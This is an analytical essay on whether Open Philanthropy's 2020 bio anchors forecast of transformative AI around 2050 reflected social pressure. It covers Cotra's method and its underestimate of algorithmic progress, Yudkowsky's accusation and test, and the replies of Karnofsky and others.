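The detail of the bill that matters most for forecasts is that evaluators would not need a licence. If companies could also choose their own evaluator, they could look for the most agreeable one, and evaluators would know that they might not be invited back after a harsh report. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

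## A case examined: Open Philanthropy's long timelines

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, attracted suspicion for forecasting a late date for human-level AI, whereas AI companies attract it for naming early ones. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) put the funder's wealth at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and her median date was about 2050. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused the organisation of letting badly formed beliefs, such as this forecast, control its money. People who had run the organisation, advised it or taken its grants replied in public. Outsiders therefore have more evidence than usual about how this forecaster behaved, though much of it comes from memory.

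### How the report reached 2050

Cotra's milestone was "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took this to mean making the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year, which would double it in less than four years.

Her method assumes that computing power is the main obstacle, and it has four steps:

1. Use comparisons with biology to guess how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
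2. Reduce that amount each year, as researchers find more efficient methods.
3. Project how much computation a developer could afford, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount catches up with the required amount.

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many operations it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra made six estimates, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she gave the anchors 90% of the weight in total and left 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

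| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Year affordable at 3.6-fold growth | Year affordable at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, practising tasks of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, practising tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
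| Brain-sized network, practising tasks of months or years | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Everything animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The years in the table come from a simplified version of her calculation. It starts from GPT-3 and assumes that affordable computation, adjusted for better methods, grows by the same factor every year:

years needed = log(operations needed ÷ 10²³) ÷ log(yearly growth)

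Cotra expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year at first. Her dates were later than those in the table because she thought the size of the world economy would eventually limit spending and better methods could help only so much. Her model gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2032, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100. Her personal forecast was similar, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

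### What she got wrong

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that much of it had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as Cotra expected, and her forecasts of chip prices and company spending were close. Her big mistake was underestimating how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halving times of two to three and a half years, because researchers could aim directly at the image test but not at transformative AI. The efficiency of the most advanced AI actually rose about threefold a year.

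Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that adjusted computation grew 10.7-fold a year (the last column of the table). In 2023, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043. When a later reviewer, John Crox, put the real growth figures into Davidson's version, the median became 2030.

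Alexander concluded that one bad estimate can ruin an otherwise good model. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the problem was more fundamental. Averaging several guesses helps when each is roughly right and the errors are random, but not when the guesses have no connection with the answer. The evolution anchor, for instance, consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. Alexander had pointed out that keeping only the middle anchor would hardly change the result. This shows that the evolution anchor didn't cause the error, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor was right.

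### Yudkowsky's charge and his test

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, the charitable movement around it, of expecting AI too late and thinking it too unlikely to destroy humanity. He wrote that these "invalidly arrived-at beliefs" had controlled funding and that the organisation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%.

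Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought money from Open Philanthropy. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on views like Cotra's and Carlsmith's. He therefore had relevant experience and a possible grudge. Unlike most accusers, he published the charge so that the accused could answer it, and he said in advance what would change his mind.

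Yudkowsky questioned the soundness of the reports' reasoning but did not accuse anyone of lying, so evidence of sincerity does not answer his complaint. When the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt described the reports as "earnest attempts" to work out the truth, Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were very earnest, but wrote, "There are higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error." He thought they had not realised how hard it is to keep beliefs about AI from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends.

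His test was whether people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had ever had power over substantial amounts of money, or whether Open Philanthropy had ever put its reputation and publicity behind their views. Invited talks by dissenters and forum posts by mid-level staff did not count. The evidence had to date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because he thought ChatGPT had changed which opinions earned people contemptuous looks.

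This is a good test in one respect, because an organisation can easily listen politely to dissenters and then ignore them, but giving them a budget commits money. A funder might pass the test by putting a believer in short timelines in charge of grants, or by spending most of its money preparing for short timelines even though it thinks they are unlikely. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the second counts.

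### Where the money went

One commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. The commenter said that many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, and that many also considered them likely. This is a recollection, but a document from the time supports part of it. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk until 2022 and later joined Anthropic, wrote that he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% within twenty years. He said this belief was important to giving AI such a high priority.

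Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky by citing probabilities he had published in 2021: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In Karnofsky's favour, these figures show that a leader of the organisation took early dates seriously. But his median was ten years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later.

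Karnofsky also recalled spending significant time between 2016 and 2022 on what the organisation should do if AI were ten, five or three years away. This kind of answer didn't persuade Yudkowsky, who compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week. He added that funders who think AI is distant, and pay for papers just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good. The commenter who had described the spending then asked whether those facts mattered to the charge at all.

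They do matter because Yudkowsky's test was about power over money, and the possibility of early AI seems to have influenced how a lot of it was spent. But nobody in the discussion named a large grant that a believer in short timelines had pushed through against colleagues who disagreed. So the replies answer one reading of the test much better than the other.

A former researcher at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question. To his frustration, they refused to give it because they did not want grantees to copy their beliefs. If this practice was common, the organisation took the danger of flattery more seriously than Yudkowsky thought. The account is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff explaining which views would govern MIRI's funding, though different staff may have behaved differently.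 Withholding opinions in meetings would also have had limited effect once Cotra's report was public.

The charge against Oxford is weaker. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the philosopher Toby Ord reports that in 2017 eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of their AGI forecast without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five of the eight had a median of 2034 or earlier. Ord read these dates from the curves, which is more reliable than recalling them from memory. William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as typical of the Oxford group, said his own timelines had been wrong but that he did not speak for the others. He also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report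 did.

### What the organisation told the public

Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) quietly, asking readers not to share its charts on social media because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and might contain errors. One commenter recalled no effort to promote the 2050 date. But in 2021 Karnofsky explained her method in a public series, and in *Forecasting transformative AI* he called it the best available way to estimate timelines. He wrote on his own blog and stressed the uncertainty, but many readers would have taken a leader's praise as the organisation's opinion.

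Defenders cited Davidson's report as evidence that Open Philanthropy also backed shorter timelines. The report came out on 23 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could say that the organisation had waited until short timelines were respectable. A commenter replied that a slow bureaucracy could not have changed course so quickly. In about eight weeks, its leaders would have had to notice the new mood, change their strategy and tell the staff. Someone would then have had to remember the supposedly suppressed report, finish it and get the communications staff to approve it.

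An engineer who had worked on Davidson's model added that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that an almost final report was ready well before ChatGPT. This is also a recollection, but it is first-hand and specific, and old versions of the spreadsheet could confirm it. It is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not prompt the work. It doesn't rule out that someone delayed publication, although a year of outside comments and checks would be an ordinary reason for the gap. Strictly, the report still fails Yudkowsky's test of publicity, because the public did not see it before ChatGPT.

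Cotra did change her mind before ChatGPT, publicly moving her median from 2050 to 2040, only eighteen years away, in August 2022. Yudkowsky's rules would exclude this because it was a forum post by an employee. But his main evidence was a report by the same employee, which she had also released in a forum post and said was not the organisation's view. If her 2020 forecast shows what Open Philanthropy believed, her 2022 forecast should be at least some evidence too. He could fairly answer that the organisation had commissioned the 2020 report and relied on it for two years.

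A similar dispute over dates arose about the risk of catastrophe. A commenter quoted Karnofsky as having little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Another commenter thought the quotation was from December 2022, too late to count, until others traced it to a post from August. In that post, Karnofsky, a leader of the organisation, publicly rejected the low estimate of risk that Yudkowsky attributed to it, at least if "takeover" meant something catastrophic.

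### The evidence on Yudkowsky's side

The commenter who described the confidential 2018 talk, where speakers took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep quiet, says the speakers worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. If so, the funder was listening to people with short timelines while the public heard mostly later dates. That supports the complaint about publicity and weakens the complaint that dissenters had no influence. Nobody has confirmed the talk, but MacAskill separately recalls that leading safety researchers began arguing for five-year timelines in 2017, and that close advisers to Open Philanthropy expected AI within ten to twenty years.

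The evidence about MIRI's grant is less direct. According to another commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have chosen any amount from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest for signalling reasons. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the funder feared for its credibility. Even if both stories are accurate, they show that Open Philanthropy worried about being associated with MIRI, which people could doubt for reasons other than its timelines. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI much more later, including $3.75 million in 2017.

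Yudkowsky's third piece of evidence was an essay contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to challenge its views on AI. He says that all the prize money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, and that he could have predicted this. But Open Philanthropy announced the winners in 2023, after his own cut-off. If opinion had shifted towards early dates by then, a funder that followed fashion should have rewarded essays arguing for them. The result could also reflect which essays people submitted, so an outsider would need to compare the winning and losing essays to check for bias.

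Yudkowsky suspected that paid forecasters had also told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, citing superforecasters' very low odds of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. A commenter objected that the superforecasters had disagreed widely with Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Forecasters trying to please the funder would have named bigger numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might secretly have wanted critics who made its own views look daring. The commenter replied that it could just as easily have wanted critics who made its views look moderate. Yudkowsky then moved somewhat towards the simpler explanation, that the superforecasters were honest and bad at forecasting AI.

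### Applying the five tests

Open Philanthropy had a motive to favour later dates, because it wanted academics and officials to take it seriously. But friendships with ambitious AI researchers favour earlier dates, and Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the technical advisers he talked to most were close friends, including Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky theorised that the staff had settled on whatever date would get the best overall reaction from everyone they cared about. Such pressure is common, but the theory would have fitted 2040 or 2070 about as well as 2050, so the date itself is little evidence for it.

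Hardly anyone disputes Open Philanthropy's sincerity. Cotra published her doubts along with her conclusion, and a commenter says that some of the organisation's advisers made unusually large profits by betting that markets underestimated AI. If the story about secrecy in 2018 is true, it is evidence that some people near the organisation kept quiet, but not that anyone there published a date they didn't believe.

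Cotra was open about her reasoning. She let readers change the numbers, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* notes that the folder of public reviews includes a critical one. She also warned that she had done "very little research" into how quickly methods improve, and her estimate of that rate turned out to matter most. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, published shortly before ChatGPT, Marius Hobbhahn argued that methods would improve faster than she expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for growth rates that nobody knew precisely. To his credit, he said he had listed his disagreements before finding out which way they would move the date.

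Daniel Kokotajlo, who called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, recalls changing its inputs to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, people did not just admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already think. The twenty-year gap shows that social pressure could have shifted the forecast a lot by influencing Cotra's choices. Her most visible adjustment, assuming slower progress than the image study found, did make the date later, but only by about three years for the middle anchor in the simplified calculation. Most of the error came from the lack of good data on large AI systems, which is hard to blame on a wish to look respectable.

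Her revision is harder to interpret. Between 2020 and 2022 she raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds. She said that this came mostly from more thinking and conversation, and less from events. If so, her first forecast had missed arguments that were already available. The revision came before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have been the cause. But opinion around her was moving the same way, so she may have been learning from other people or conforming to them.

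The critic titotal pointed out that nobody can call the timelines wrong before transformative AI arrives, and the world economy is nowhere near growing by 20% a year. Matthew Barnett, who lost his bet against fast progress, still expects transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, around 2045. Alexander, who had AGI in mind, thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. They disagree partly because an AI could match people at most work some years before the effect appeared in economic growth.

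Yudkowsky is hard to score because he avoided naming dates. In 2021 he wrote that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. One commenter used his bet with Caplan and a half-joking tweet to infer a median of 2028–2030 for AI able to kill everyone. By that estimate, Yudkowsky will have been closer than Cotra if such AI arrives before about 2037. He objected that he had really told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. Her timelines do now look too long, but he took less risk by giving only a direction than she did by publishing a distribution.

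### Whether good decisions need good predictions

Karnofsky now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031. He accepts that his earlier timelines may count as bad, but denies that this would make his decisions bad. He argues that predicting anything well takes a lot of work, and that a decision-maker should do only as much as the decision requires. He compares himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk without working out the probability of every future price.

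The argument depends on how close the options are in expected value. Suppose an urgent project will do 100 units of good if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and none otherwise, while a patient project will do 8 units whenever AI arrives. The urgent project is better if the chance of AI by 2036 is above 8%. Someone who says 10% and someone who says 50% should both fund it, so the difference between their forecasts is harmless. But if the patient project does 30 units of good, the threshold rises to 30%, and the first forecaster should fund the patient project while the second funds the urgent one.

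Karnofsky thinks he was mostly in the first situation, because a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He also thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. As he remembers it, they wanted more money for technical safety research, less for policy, and faster spending in general. He says he would not wish for more of that attitude to spending even if AGI were now a year away.

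Karnofsky is judging his own decisions here, so outsiders have reason to check. They would have to look at the grants and the applications Open Philanthropy turned down, and ask which ones a funder with a median forecast of 2035 would have treated differently. Karnofsky likewise says that critics should identify the bad decisions and explain what was wrong with them. Yudkowsky's post does not do this for any grant.

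The defence also applies only to the organisation's own choices. Open Philanthropy could spread its money over many projects and prepare for several dates at once. A student who read in 2020 that transformative AI was about thirty years away, and chose a long training programme on that basis, had only one career to plan and so depended much more on the date being right.
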